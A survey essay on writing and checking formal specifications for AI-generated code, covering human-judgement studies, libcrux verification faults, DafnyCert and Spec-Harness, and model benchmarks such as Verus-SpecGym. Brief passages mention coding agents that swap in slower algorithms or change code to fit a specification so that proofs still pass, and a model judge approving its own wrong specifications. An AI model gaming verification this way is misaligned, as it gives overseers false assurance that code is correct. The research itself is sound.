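A general rule covers more cases than a test, but it is harder to get right. Lahiri writes a postcondition for the reading that gives [1, 3, 4]. It requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input and no other numbers. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], as intended, but it allows [4, 3, 1] and [1, 1, 3, 4], which contains a duplicate. A test expecting [1, 3, 4] would have ruled out both, though only for that one input.

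Domain-specific languages avoid some of this difficulty because each describes only one kind of thing. Lahiri cites 3DGen, a system in which models translate prose standards for network protocols into a language for message formats. A verified tool then turns each description into a parser. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats. But somebody had to build the language first, and the language can't express other kinds of requirements, such as who may read a medical record.

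Working programmers may be unwilling to write even contracts. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase (Experience report)* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to introduce verification tools at the defence company BAE Systems. The engineers there had little interest in tools that required a new specification or annotation language. They were used to unit tests, and found it hard to turn separate test cases into one statement covering all of them. They also had no documented requirements for individual functions that they could translate into specifications. In one trial, a five-line loop that adds the numbers from 0 to 9 needed seven lines of annotation. Its postcondition required only that the result be greater than 0, although the correct sum is 45.

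Structured sentences require less of designers. EARS, a notation used by Amazon's coding tool Kiro, supplies templates such as "When [trigger], the system shall [response]". For the message buffer, a designer might write, "When the program sends a message, the buffer shall contain nothing from an earlier message." The template makes the designer name the event and the required result, which are both missing from "copy the message into the buffer". But the designer still has to think of earlier messages, and somebody has to translate the sentence into logic before a verifier can check it.

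Gherkin, a similar notation, uses the words "given", "when" and "then" to describe a starting situation, an event and an expected result. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), ten people assessed Gherkin specifications that models had written from food-safety law. They left 105 comments across 120 assessments. Of those comments, 64 pointed out possible problems, and every participant raised at least three. People can evidently criticise specifications in this form, but the number of comments doesn't show how many problems they missed.

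Specification-driven coding tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise a whole project around written requirements. Lahiri grants that this makes code easier to trace to a requirement, but points out that the requirements remain informal text, so no tool can mechanically check the code against them. Research on whether such workflows help is at an early stage. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (2026), for example, proposes a user study but has no results yet.

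The user can also let a model write the specifications and only approve them. Models are fairly good at this. According to Lahiri, postconditions that models wrote from plain-language descriptions caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of faults from large Java projects. He also argues for proposing module-wide rules, because one good rule can replace hundreds of single-function specifications and leave the user less to review. Brun and colleagues imagine a conversation in which the system gathers requirements from plain language, test cases and counterexamples, and keeps the formal text for internal use. They suggest that users could also express intent with screenshots or videos of similar software. The user's approval covers only the examples and descriptions they saw unless somebody reads the formal text, and then its value depends on how well that person can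 judge it.

### Can people judge the formal text they approve?

Formulas about time are a common way to state what a system must do, but even people trained in them often misread them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic, in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022). The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk where the speaker made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed.

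The team first had 90 students write and answer questions, then used the most revealing ones to test two more groups of students and a group of researchers who already knew the logic. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Putting a formula into English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

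The researchers answered fewer questions than the students and could use any notation, so the groups aren't strictly comparable. But all three groups made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them, which supports having a model write the formula and a person check it.

When reading formulas, students most often misunderstood "until". In everyday English, "the account stays locked until the owner resets the password" can be true even if the owner never does. In this logic, "x until y" also requires y to happen eventually, so a system whose owner never resets the password violates the formula. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 in the last group made this mistake at least once.

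The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, a formula such as "if the user is not logged in, no record is visible" applies only to the first moment of a run. A program could show records to logged-out users at every later moment and still meet the specification, so a proof would not reveal the error.

Greenman and colleagues asked people what a formula means. Someone who approves a specification has a harder task, because they must judge whether everything it allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL* (short for "Surprisingly Tricky Logic"), tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom knew formal methods well. Participants saw a starting position in a game of capture the flag on a small grid, and a set of rules for the blue team written in signal temporal logic, which can also express time limits. They had to decide whether every plan that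 obeyed the rules would win, some plan that obeyed them could lose, or no plan could obey them.

Each person judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would score about 50% on average. Participants approved specifications more often than they rejected them, both when the specifications were valid and when they allowed the blue team to lose.

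Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The same habit would lead someone to approve a weak specification because the program they have in mind meets it, without considering the other programs that also meet it.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. They preferred the English but were not significantly more accurate with it. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The task was an unfamiliar game, so the 45% is weak evidence of how well engineers would check their own systems, but there was hardly any better evidence. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from the previous decade that claimed such formulas were understandable to people, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

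A newer study used material closer to everyday programming. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions with postconditions written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Participants were told to assume the function was right and judge whether the postcondition described it correctly. They accepted 74% of the correct postconditions but rejected only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the same as guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. Neither programming experience nor experience writing assertions predicted who did well.

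The largest gap was for a function that returns the sorted, unique elements common to two lists. Of the people who saw the correct postcondition, 92% accepted it, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one rejected it. The incorrect postcondition kept repeated elements from the first list, so for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1].

Plain-language comments beside the postconditions did not help overall, even when they were exact. Accuracy was 54% with comments that left out part of the postcondition and 63% with no comments, but this difference was not statistically significant. The difference between partial and exact comments was significant. Confidence rose without an overall gain in accuracy, which is a warning for tools that explain formal text to users. *claimcheck* (Amster, 2026) has one model translate a specification back into English and another compare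 the translation with the requirement, but a person shown the same translation might become more confident without judging the specification more accurately.

In this experiment, a postcondition counted as "incorrect" if it rejected some right answer. A verifier can expose that mistake, because correct code fails to meet the specification (unless a model then changes the code to fit). Weak specifications are more dangerous because correct code meets them, so the verifier gives no warning. Kaufman and colleagues asked participants to rate how completely each postcondition described its function, and compared the ratings with an automatic measure of how many bugs the postcondition could catch. The correlation was weak, at 0.18.

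Experts miss this weakness too. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for the same common-elements task. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", even though an empty list would always satisfy it. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, but did not require every shared element to appear in the result.

*SpecSyn* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In it, 17 graduate students trained in a specification language for C rated one tool's model-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But they rated how clear and faithful the specifications seemed, and nobody tested whether the students could find errors in them. Given how confident people are when they are wrong, the high ratings are weak evidence that the specifications are good.

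Kaufman and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they judged postconditions. When people rejected one, they had usually worked through a specific input on which it failed, often to confirm a suspicion. They were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition. In the larger experiment, people spent an average of 97 seconds on postconditions they wrongly accepted and 123 seconds on those they correctly rejected. Both results suggest that a tool should show people concrete cases before asking for approval.

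### The person as the weak point

Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that tools should rely on people's approval at all. Many people who program with AI accept whatever the model proposes. If a verification tool keeps asking them to confirm specifications, resolve ambiguities and decide what to do about failed proofs, he argues, they become the weakest link in a process meant to guarantee security. The studies above support him. So does the evidence from the software company described earlier, where reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment as the volume grew.

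One of his examples is Astrogator, a system that checks programs for setting up computers. The user confirms a formal query written in a language designed to be easy to read, and Astrogator compares the program's effects with that query. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified 83% of the correct ones and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. Livshits objects that developers must still deal with the cases it can't settle, and that developers in the habit of accepting everything are poorly prepared to do so.

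His alternative is to enforce security rules while the model writes the code. The model could not, for example, produce an array access without a bounds check, or put a user's text into a web page without first making it harmless. This is difficult for models that write one token at a time, because an unfinished program that hasn't yet cleaned up its input may still do so later. Livshits therefore favours diffusion models, which generate the whole program at once, so a tool can check a rule against all of it. He expects local rules to be enough for many flaws because most security fixes change only a line or two. However, a short fix can still depend on code elsewhere, as the PJSIP function showed. Livshits reports no experiment of his own to support the proposal.

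He has a good case for leaving the user out when a rule is the same for every program, such as the rule that an array must not overflow. But his rules would not settle what happens to the leftover cells in `CopyArray`, because that depends on how the program will use the buffer. Lahiri replies to this kind of objection that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Using a model as the judge doesn't remove the errors either. In *Verus-SpecGym*, a model judge accepted 49 of 191 specifications that tests had shown to be wrong.

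It makes sense to enforce the universal rules automatically and ask users only about decisions that nobody else can make. Those questions should be few, and as easy to answer as the choice between [1, 2, 3, 4] and [1, 3, 4]. Siu and colleagues recommend giving people several specifications to choose from, so that they have less opportunity to simply approve one, and showing examples of what each allows.

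For `CopyArray`, a tool could take the two contradictory rules for the leftover cells and look for an input on which they give different results. Suppose the buffer holds PASSWORD and the program copies in HI. One rule leaves HI followed by six blanks, and the other leaves HISSWORD. A designer who has never read a postcondition could see that HISSWORD leaks part of the old contents. None of the studies above has tested this kind of question on people, and a person or model would still have to supply both rules first.

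## Finding errors in specifications that pass proof

People often miss errors when they read formal specifications, so researchers have developed ways to test a specification much as they would test a program. Faults found in real verified systems show which tests are useful.

### Faults in a verified cryptographic library

Libcrux is a cryptographic library written in Rust by the company Cryspen. Cryspen translates parts of it into F* and proves that those parts never crash and that they compute the right results. In February 2026, another cryptography company, Symbolic Software, began publishing faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen. Nine were in unverified code, and one of those caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs. The table shows seven of the thirteen.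 Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) counts sixteen faults across six projects.

| Fault | Where it was | Effect on the running program | Why no proof caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty substitute for a missing processor instruction | Code | Wrong keys and signatures on some computers | Nobody had verified this code |
| Message counter too small | Code | Repeats one-time values after 4.3 billion messages | Nobody had verified this code |
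| Limit too high in a signature check | Code | Accepts signatures that the standard forbids | Nobody had verified this code |
| Wrong rounding constant | Specification | None | The build skipped the proof |
| Missing step in encryption | Specification | None | The build skipped the proof |
| Claim that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Lemma | None | The default build skipped the check |
| Multiplication defined as squaring | Description of the hardware | None | F* took the rules for it on trust |

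The first three are ordinary bugs outside the proofs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) describes a counter in hpke-rs that numbers messages so that no two use the same one-time value. The counter had 32 bits, and in the version that users run, it returned to zero without an error when it overflowed. Repeating a one-time value can let an attacker recover the contents of messages.

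The signature fault was in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The recipient must reject a signature if any number in one part of it reaches a limit, which is 130,994 for the smallest version of the scheme. The signing code used the right limit, but the checking code doubled one term and used 262,066. The format can't hold a number above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything. A dishonest signer could therefore make a signature that libcrux accepts and other software rejects. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026), Cryspen had marked 27 modules for verification, including arithmetic and encoding, but had left out the top-level code for signing and checking. GitLab's security advisory *libcrux-ml-dsa* confirms the fault.

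The rounding error was in the specification itself, and anyone can check it by hand. ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, compresses numbers below 3,329 into d bits and later expands them again. To expand y, a program multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Adding half the divisor and then dropping the remainder does the rounding:

⌊(3329 × y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

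Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329. When d is 1 and y is 0, the specification gives 832, while the standard and Cryspen's Rust code both give 0.

An attempt to prove that the code matched the wrong formula should have failed and exposed the error, because the two disagree. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", is therefore wrong to argue that even a finished proof would have shown the code correct against that formula. The error went undetected because Cryspen's build settings made F* accept the relevant module without checking it, although the project's status page listed the module as proved. The missing step in the encryption specification went undetected for the same reason. The false lemma was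 missed because the default build skipped modules that were slow to check, and Symbolic Software found no automated build that included them.

Running every proof would not have exposed the error in multiplication. To reason about fast code for Intel processors, F* needs a description of what the processor's instructions do. In Cryspen's description, a function meant to multiply x by y multiplied x by itself, so 3 times 5 came out as 9. The same file listed rules for this function that F* accepted without proof, such as the rule that multiplying by zero gives zero. The rules contradict the definition, but a setting kept the solver from using the definition. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on the file is unsound. That is right in principle, because a prover can derive anything from a contradiction, but a proof that used only the rules would probably still reach true conclusions,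 since the rules describe real multiplication.

Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that its guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He took the blame for the faulty substitute instruction, which his test machines had never run. His reply came out on the same day as Symbolic Software's post about the specification errors and doesn't address them. His claim about bugs may still be true of the verified code, because the code was right where the specification was wrong.

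Bhargavan also gives a rare long-term record for HACL*, an older verified library. In nine years, its developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found faults in the unverified support code, which has only 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 generated from verified source. Ordinary testing and review are still the way to find those faults.

Symbolic Software has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it later released a competitor to hpke-rs. But Cryspen fixed several of the faults, and Cryspen (2026) credits Kobeissi with reporting two of them. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen promises to publish an advisory with every release that fixes bugs, starting in February 2026.

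### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A completed proof would have revealed the error in the rounding formula because the formula specified something wrong, but a proof does not reveal when a specification leaves something out.

IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, keeps copies of the same data on several machines. A client that gets no answer may send its request again, and the service has to recognise the repeat, or it might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's code did recognise repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this. In a 2017 study of three verified distributed systems, Fonseca and colleagues found faults in the systems' specifications. As Silva and colleagues recount, Fonseca's team wrote a small patch that stopped IronFleet from recognising repeats, and Dafny still verified the system.

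IronFleet's users were safe as long as nobody changed the code that handles repeats. The gap in the specification becomes more dangerous when a model rewrites code guided only by the specification. An agent rewriting IronFleet could leave out the handling of repeats and still produce a valid proof, just as agents in the *Vero* tests swapped in slower algorithms.

In the verified compiler CompCert, the omission was in the model of the processor. CompCert's proof shows that a compiled program behaves like its source code, according to a formal model of the processor's instructions. Silva and colleagues cite a 2011 study which found that the model for PowerPC processors set no limit on the width of an immediate field, the part of an instruction that holds a constant. The proof therefore covered instructions that no real processor could represent, such as one with the number 100,000 in a 16-bit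 field. No proof about the compiler could have exposed this error, because every proof relied on the model, so finding it required comparing the model with the real processor.

### Testing a specification on examples

One way to test a specification is to give it inputs and outputs for which somebody already knows the right answer. Lahiri defines two measures for this. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every correct pair of input and output. To measure completeness, a tool alters the correct outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

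completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried

Both measures can be taken before anyone writes the program. A postcondition may contain phrases such as "for every x", which a computer can't always check by running the postcondition as code, so Lahiri and colleagues developed a way to evaluate such postconditions symbolically on a particular input and output.

The common-elements specification that experts had wrongly labelled "strong" shows what the measures add. Its first rule, slightly simplified, was

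```
forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
```

and its second rule said that the result contains no duplicates. The arrow `==>` means "if … then", which is why an empty list passes. The repair is to change `==>` to `<==>`, "if and only if", which also requires everything in both lists to appear in the result.

Suppose the lists are [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. Both versions of the specification accept the correct answer, [2, 3], so both are sound on this test. Here is how they treat five altered answers.

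| Altered answer | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
|---|---|---|
| [ ] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [2, 2, 3] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 2] | Accepts | Accepts |

On these five, completeness rises from 40% to 80%. It doesn't reach 100% because neither version specifies the order of the result, and [3, 2] may be a correct answer. Lahiri therefore measures completeness as the share of altered outputs that the specification rejects, instead of requiring it to reject them all.

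In the full evaluation, the measures exposed three specifications that people had labelled wrongly and two that contained copying errors. But the scores depend heavily on the examples. A specification that accepts a few correct outputs may reject others that nobody tried. The altered outputs should also resemble mistakes that people and models make, unlike the random ones used to build SAFE.

### Changing the program

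A tool can also mutate the program. It makes a small change, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and runs the verifier again. If the altered program, called a mutant, still verifies, the specification may be too weak to rule out the change. Fonseca and colleagues' patch to IronFleet was a mutation of this kind, made by hand.

A tool can also alter the specification. If a stricter version still fits the same program, the original left out something that the program does. IronSpec, a tool from 2024, combines altered specifications with sanity checks and extra proofs. Silva and colleagues report that it uncovered ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass verification.

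A surviving mutant doesn't always reveal a weakness, because some changes have no effect. In the array-copying loop, replacing `k < source.Length` with `k != source.Length` doesn't change the program's behavior, since `k` rises one step at a time. Someone has to examine the survivors to find out which ones behave differently from the original.

Many tools avoid this work by reporting a mutation score, the share of mutants that fail verification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) uses a short Java method, `changeCase`, to show what this score misses. The method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a precondition that the input lies between "A" and "z" in the standard character order, and a postcondition that required only that a lower-case letter become some capital letter.

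A Java verifier accepted this specification even though its postcondition is too weak and its precondition is too strict. The postcondition allows "b" to become "Q" and "B" to become anything. The precondition forbids "+", which the method handles correctly.

A mutation tool made 33 mutants of the method. The model's specification scored 0.36, an empty specification scored 0.09, and an exact one scored 0.94. The score ranks the three correctly but doesn't show that the postcondition should be tighter and the precondition looser. Removing the faulty precondition raised the score only to 0.39, and that gain came from a mutant on which the verifier failed for an unrelated reason. Two mutants behave like the original method, so the score can never reach 1, and an author can't tell from it when the specification is finished. If an author's change makes the postcondition wrong, the original program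 no longer verifies and has no score.

Spec-Harness, Misu and colleagues' tool, reports four scores instead of one. It tests the precondition and the postcondition separately, and distinguishes rules that are too strict from rules that are too loose.

| Score | What it tests | Example from `changeCase` |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Whether the postcondition accepts right results | It accepts "b" becoming "B" |
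| Postcondition completeness | Whether it rejects wrong results | It fails to reject "b" becoming "Q" |
| Precondition correctness | Whether the precondition permits valid inputs | It wrongly forbids "+" |
| Precondition completeness | Whether it forbids inputs on which the method fails | There are no such inputs |

A low score for postcondition completeness means the postcondition needs tightening, and a low score for precondition correctness means the precondition needs loosening. To run each test, Spec-Harness removes the method's body, fixes an input and an output, and has the verifier check whether the condition being tested holds. A coding agent can use the four scores while it writes. But Spec-Harness builds its tests partly by running the existing program, so a specification that matches the program's buggy behavior could score well.

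Misu and colleagues also show why a verifier's acceptance is a poor goal. Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, starts with many standard statements about a program and deletes each one that the verifier disproves. The verifier accepted its specifications for 94% of 120 Java methods, more than for any language model in the comparison. But across two benchmarks, a sixth of its accepted specifications had no postcondition.

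### Proving that a specification is weak or strong

Silva and colleagues built DafnyCert to replace scores with evidence that anyone can recheck. A specification is weak if it allows more than one outcome for some permitted input. To show that a specification is weak, DafnyCert looks for a second program that also verifies against it, and an input on which the two programs give different results. It records the second program and the input in a certificate, as it did for the ladder function described earlier.

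DafnyCert first tries to prove that the specification is strong. It writes a short program that calls the original function twice with the same input, and asks Dafny to prove that the two results are equal. Dafny uses only a function's specification when it checks a call, so it has to prove that

for all x, y₁ and y₂, if P(x), Q(x, y₁) and Q(x, y₂) hold, then y₁ = y₂

where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. A successful proof means that the specification never allows two different results. The original function has already passed verification, so there is also at least one allowed result.

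A precondition that no input can meet would make this proof succeed for the wrong reason. DafnyCert therefore adds a false statement at the end of the short program and checks it again. If Dafny can prove the false statement, the precondition is contradictory and DafnyCert rejects the certificate. Dafny may still fail to detect a contradiction.

If Dafny can't prove that the results are equal, DafnyCert searches for a weakness.

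1. It generates up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition and records what the original program returns for each.
2. It makes mutants of the program and keeps those that Dafny verifies against the unchanged specification.
3. It runs the surviving mutants on the same inputs and looks for a different result.
4. When it finds one, it writes a certificate and has Dafny check the certificate from the beginning.

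Suitable inputs can be hard to find. The ladder function, for example, needs a list of positive numbers in strictly increasing order, which random generation almost never produces. DafnyCert recognizes common kinds of precondition and builds inputs that satisfy them. This raised the share of functions for which it found at least one usable input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

The crudest mutation, which replaces a function's whole body with default values as in the ladder example, was also the most efficient. In a sample with 431 weak specifications, this change alone exposed 69%, which means those specifications were so loose that a program doing no real work could meet them.

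DafnyCert's proof of strength builds on VEB-Check, an earlier method that came with the benchmark VeriEquivBench. VEB-Check calls the function once and compares the result with an arbitrary value that it assumes meets the postcondition. Dafny can prove less about an arbitrary value than about one that a function has returned. For example, it may be unable to prove that an array existed before the call. VEB-Check can therefore fail on a strong specification, and it cannot prove that a specification is weak.

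Silva and colleagues compared the two on 3,910 verified functions from VeriEquivBench and another benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis.

| | VEB-Check | DafnyCert |
|---|---|---|
| Proved strong, out of 587 | 453 | 515 |
| Proved weak, out of 3,323 | 0 | 3,055 |
| Computing time | 2.1 hours | 58 hours |

DafnyCert left 340 functions undecided. The researchers completed four certificates by hand, and a coding agent completed the other 336 for about $90. Nobody has to trust the agent, because a separate program and Dafny check every certificate the same way, whoever wrote it.

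The undecided functions also provided a test of mutation scores. DafnyCert had calculated scores for 324 of them, and 72 of these turned out to have strong specifications. Surviving mutants had lowered the scores of 61 of the 72, even though those mutants behaved the same as the original functions. Another 21 specifications were weak despite perfect scores. Treating every imperfect score as a sign of weakness did little better than chance on these functions.

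The certificates contradicted many of the benchmarks' own labels. Among VeriEquivBench files that contain a single function, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong were weak. A language model had been asked to write a strong and a weak specification for each problem, and each label recorded which kind the model had been asked for. In Dafny-Synthesis, where people labelled the functions, about one in ten of those labelled strong were weak. Both collections consist of short exercises, so the results don't show how common weak specifications are in industrial software.

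### Strong specifications that are wrong

DafnyCert checks whether a specification allows only one result, not whether that result is the intended one. Cryspen's decompression formula gives exactly one answer for every input, so it would pass this kind of check even though it is wrong. Testing it on one known pair, 0 expanding to 0, would have exposed the error. Published cryptography standards come with many such examples. Cryspen tests its code on them, and testing the specification on them too would probably have revealed both the wrong constant and the missing step in encryption.

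In a similar case from Dafny-Synthesis, people had labelled a specification weak, but DafnyCert proved it strong. When the researchers read the specification, they found that it determined a single result, but not the one the task describes.

A weak specification can also be the right one. The repaired specification for common elements still allows both [2, 3] and [3, 2], so DafnyCert would classify it as weak. If the owner doesn't care about the order, requiring one would rule out good programs for no benefit. Some of the human labels that DafnyCert contradicted may therefore have been reasonable judgements about what a task required. DafnyCert's definition also doesn't cover programs that are meant to give random results.

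A certificate of weakness could help the owner decide whether a second result is acceptable because, like the question about removing duplicates, it shows one input and two different results. DafnyCert also finds the program that produces the second result, so nobody has to think of it in advance. Silva and colleagues used the certificates to check labels and have not tested them as questions for designers.

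## How faithfully language models translate requirements

Researchers have used tests like these to measure how often a language model turns a plain-language requirement into the right specification. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) ran an early large study, *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* They gave models the comment describing a function and asked for a postcondition written as an assertion, which a computer can check while the program runs.

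On a set of Python exercises, GPT-4 wrote correct postconditions for up to 96% of the problems. A postcondition counted as correct if the reference solution met it on every test, so weak ones could pass. To measure their strength, the researchers had models write many solutions to each problem and kept the wrong ones. On average, the correct postconditions detected up to 81% of these wrong solutions.

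The Defects4J result that Lahiri cites comes from the same study. Postconditions caught 64 real bugs, or about one in eight. One bug was in a function that reverses the direction of a line but kept only about ten digits of the direction. From the comment "a new line with reversed direction", GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that the new direction must equal the negative of the old one, which the faulty function fails. Catching a bug takes only one true and relevant property, so these results don't show how often a model can write a full specification.

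### Running specifications against contest tests

*Verus-SpecGym*, published in May 2026, tests whether agents can write full specifications. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. An agent receives the problem text, three sample tests, Verus documentation and advice from Verus experts. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 to write a precondition and a postcondition, but not the program itself.

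Four kinds of test then check the specification. The examples in the table are for the task of finding the first position of 20 in the sorted array [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], counting from 0.

| Kind of test | Right verdict | Average number per problem | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | Accept | 80 | The array above |
| Invalid input | Reject | 21 | [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted |
| Right answer | Accept | 78 | Position 1 |
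| Wrong answer | Reject | 55 | Position 3, which holds a later 20 |

Most of the invalid inputs and wrong answers come from "hacks" on Codeforces, in which a contestant submits an input that they expect to break a rival's program. A successful hack leaves a record of the input and the wrong answer that the rival's program gave.

A Verus specification is a statement in logic, so it doesn't normally run. The evaluator first adds each test to the specification as an assertion and has Verus try to prove the right verdict. If the proof fails, a second tool turns the specification into an ordinary Rust function and runs it on the test. This works for conditions such as "for every i from 0 to n", because the function can try each value of i. A specification passes only if it gives the right verdict on every test.

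| Model | Accepts every valid input and right answer | Passes every test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The gap between the two columns consists of specifications that accept everything they should but also something they shouldn't. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote such specifications for nearly a fifth of all tasks. The three models at the bottom often failed because their specifications didn't compile. Even Gemini's success rate fell from 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on the hardest. Newer models may do better, but the requirements in contest problems are far more precise than those most customers give.

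### What the models got wrong

In one problem, contestants must split the whole numbers from l to r into pairs so that the greatest common divisor of each pair is 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that no pair contain two even numbers. This rule is necessary, because two even numbers share the divisor 2, but it doesn't exclude pairs that share other divisors. For the numbers 3 to 6, the specification accepted the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

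In another problem, the program must choose four sticks that form the rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this measure but never used it in the postcondition, so its specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. In one test it accepted sides of 9 and 15, for which P²/S is about 17.1, although four sticks of length 1 would have given 16. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal numbers. It accepted a rectangle with sides of 12 and 1 when none of the sticks had length 12.

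Gemini made the opposite mistake on a problem about counting the points with whole-number coordinates inside a set of circles. Its postcondition used a long, complicated definition of the count that rejected correct answers. Claude Opus 4.6 counted the points column by column and got the specification right.

### Why a model judge misses errors

The model judge in *Verus-SpecGym* that accepted 49 of 191 wrong specifications was GPT-5.3-Codex, judging specifications it had written. It also accepted 310 of the 336 specifications that had passed the tests. Keeping only the specifications it accepted would therefore cut the share of wrong ones from 36% to 14%.

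A judge has to think of a pair such as (3, 6) to reject "not both even", because the rule looks sensible without one. The team cites earlier evidence that models are poor at inventing inputs that break almost-correct programs, and judging a specification probably takes the same skill. An executable test already contains the input and the wrong answer, so nobody has to think of them. The team didn't report results for a judge that hadn't written the specifications.

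### Specifications for incorrect programs

Verifying existing code adds a difficulty, because the model sees both the requirement and a program that may not meet it. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (October 2026), using 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Three models received each program and its requirement, without being told that the program was wrong, and wrote a specification and proof annotations for Frama-C. The team switched off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may understate what the models can do.

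A faithful specification should make the verifier reject an incorrect program, but the verifier may also reject the program because the specification is wrong or the proof is too hard. The team therefore used test cases to sort the specifications into groups.

| Outcome for the 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification not well formed | 413 | 176 | 390 |
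| Program rejected, specification consistent with the requirement | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Program rejected, specification inconsistent with the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Program accepted, specification copies its mistake | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Program accepted, specification too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Could not classify | 82 | 303 | 116 |

Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a well-formed specification that was consistent with the requirement. This may be an underestimate for GPT-5.5, because the tests often couldn't classify its complex specifications.

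Frama-C accepted 185 incorrect programs across the three models. In 111 of these, the specification had copied the program's mistake, and in 74 it was too weak. The difference between the two counts was large for GPT-5.5 but tiny for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This sorting was automatic and agreed only moderately with human judgement. However, people who classified a sample of 150 specifications also found more copied mistakes (48) than weak specifications (27).

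Suppose the loop in `CopyArray` stops one cell too early. A model that reads this loop might write a postcondition covering every cell except the last, and the verifier would accept the program. A postcondition that copies a mistake can also be precise, and a tool like DafnyCert would then rate the specification as strong.

Wang and colleagues also compared formal specifications with HoarePrompt, which has a model reason in plain language about what is true at each step of a program. On a subset of 557 programs, GPT-5.5 with HoarePrompt accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the incorrect ones. When GPT-5.5 wrote formal specifications, Frama-C accepted only about a quarter of the correct programs. It also accepted few incorrect ones, about 4% in the full set, so the formal method's main weakness was rejecting correct programs. HoarePrompt's verdict was more useful in this test,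 but it is a model's opinion and does not prove that a program is correct.

### Scores that say little about meaning

Many pipelines check a specification only by type-checking it, which confirms that its names and types fit together but not that it matches the requirement. A mistranslation such as "not both even" would pass. In *Beyond Type-checking* (October 2026), Nair, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in four set-ups on the 350 Lean tasks in VERINA and CLEVER. Between 69% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that passed type-checking, depending on the set-up and benchmark.

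Testing outputs isn't enough either. The team wrote a specification by hand that accepted every right output in its tests and rejected every wrong one, but its precondition excluded every input the function was supposed to handle. The valid-input tests in *Verus-SpecGym* would catch this mistake. Nair and colleagues couldn't measure how often models make it.

A third method compares the model's specification with a reference specification, but the reference may be wrong, as many of CLEVER's are. CLEVER's reference for the area of a triangle has a misplaced condition, so it would accept 999 as the area when the base is 2 and the height is 3. GPT-5.6 Sol's specification correctly required 3, but anyone who assumed the reference was right would count this as the model's error.

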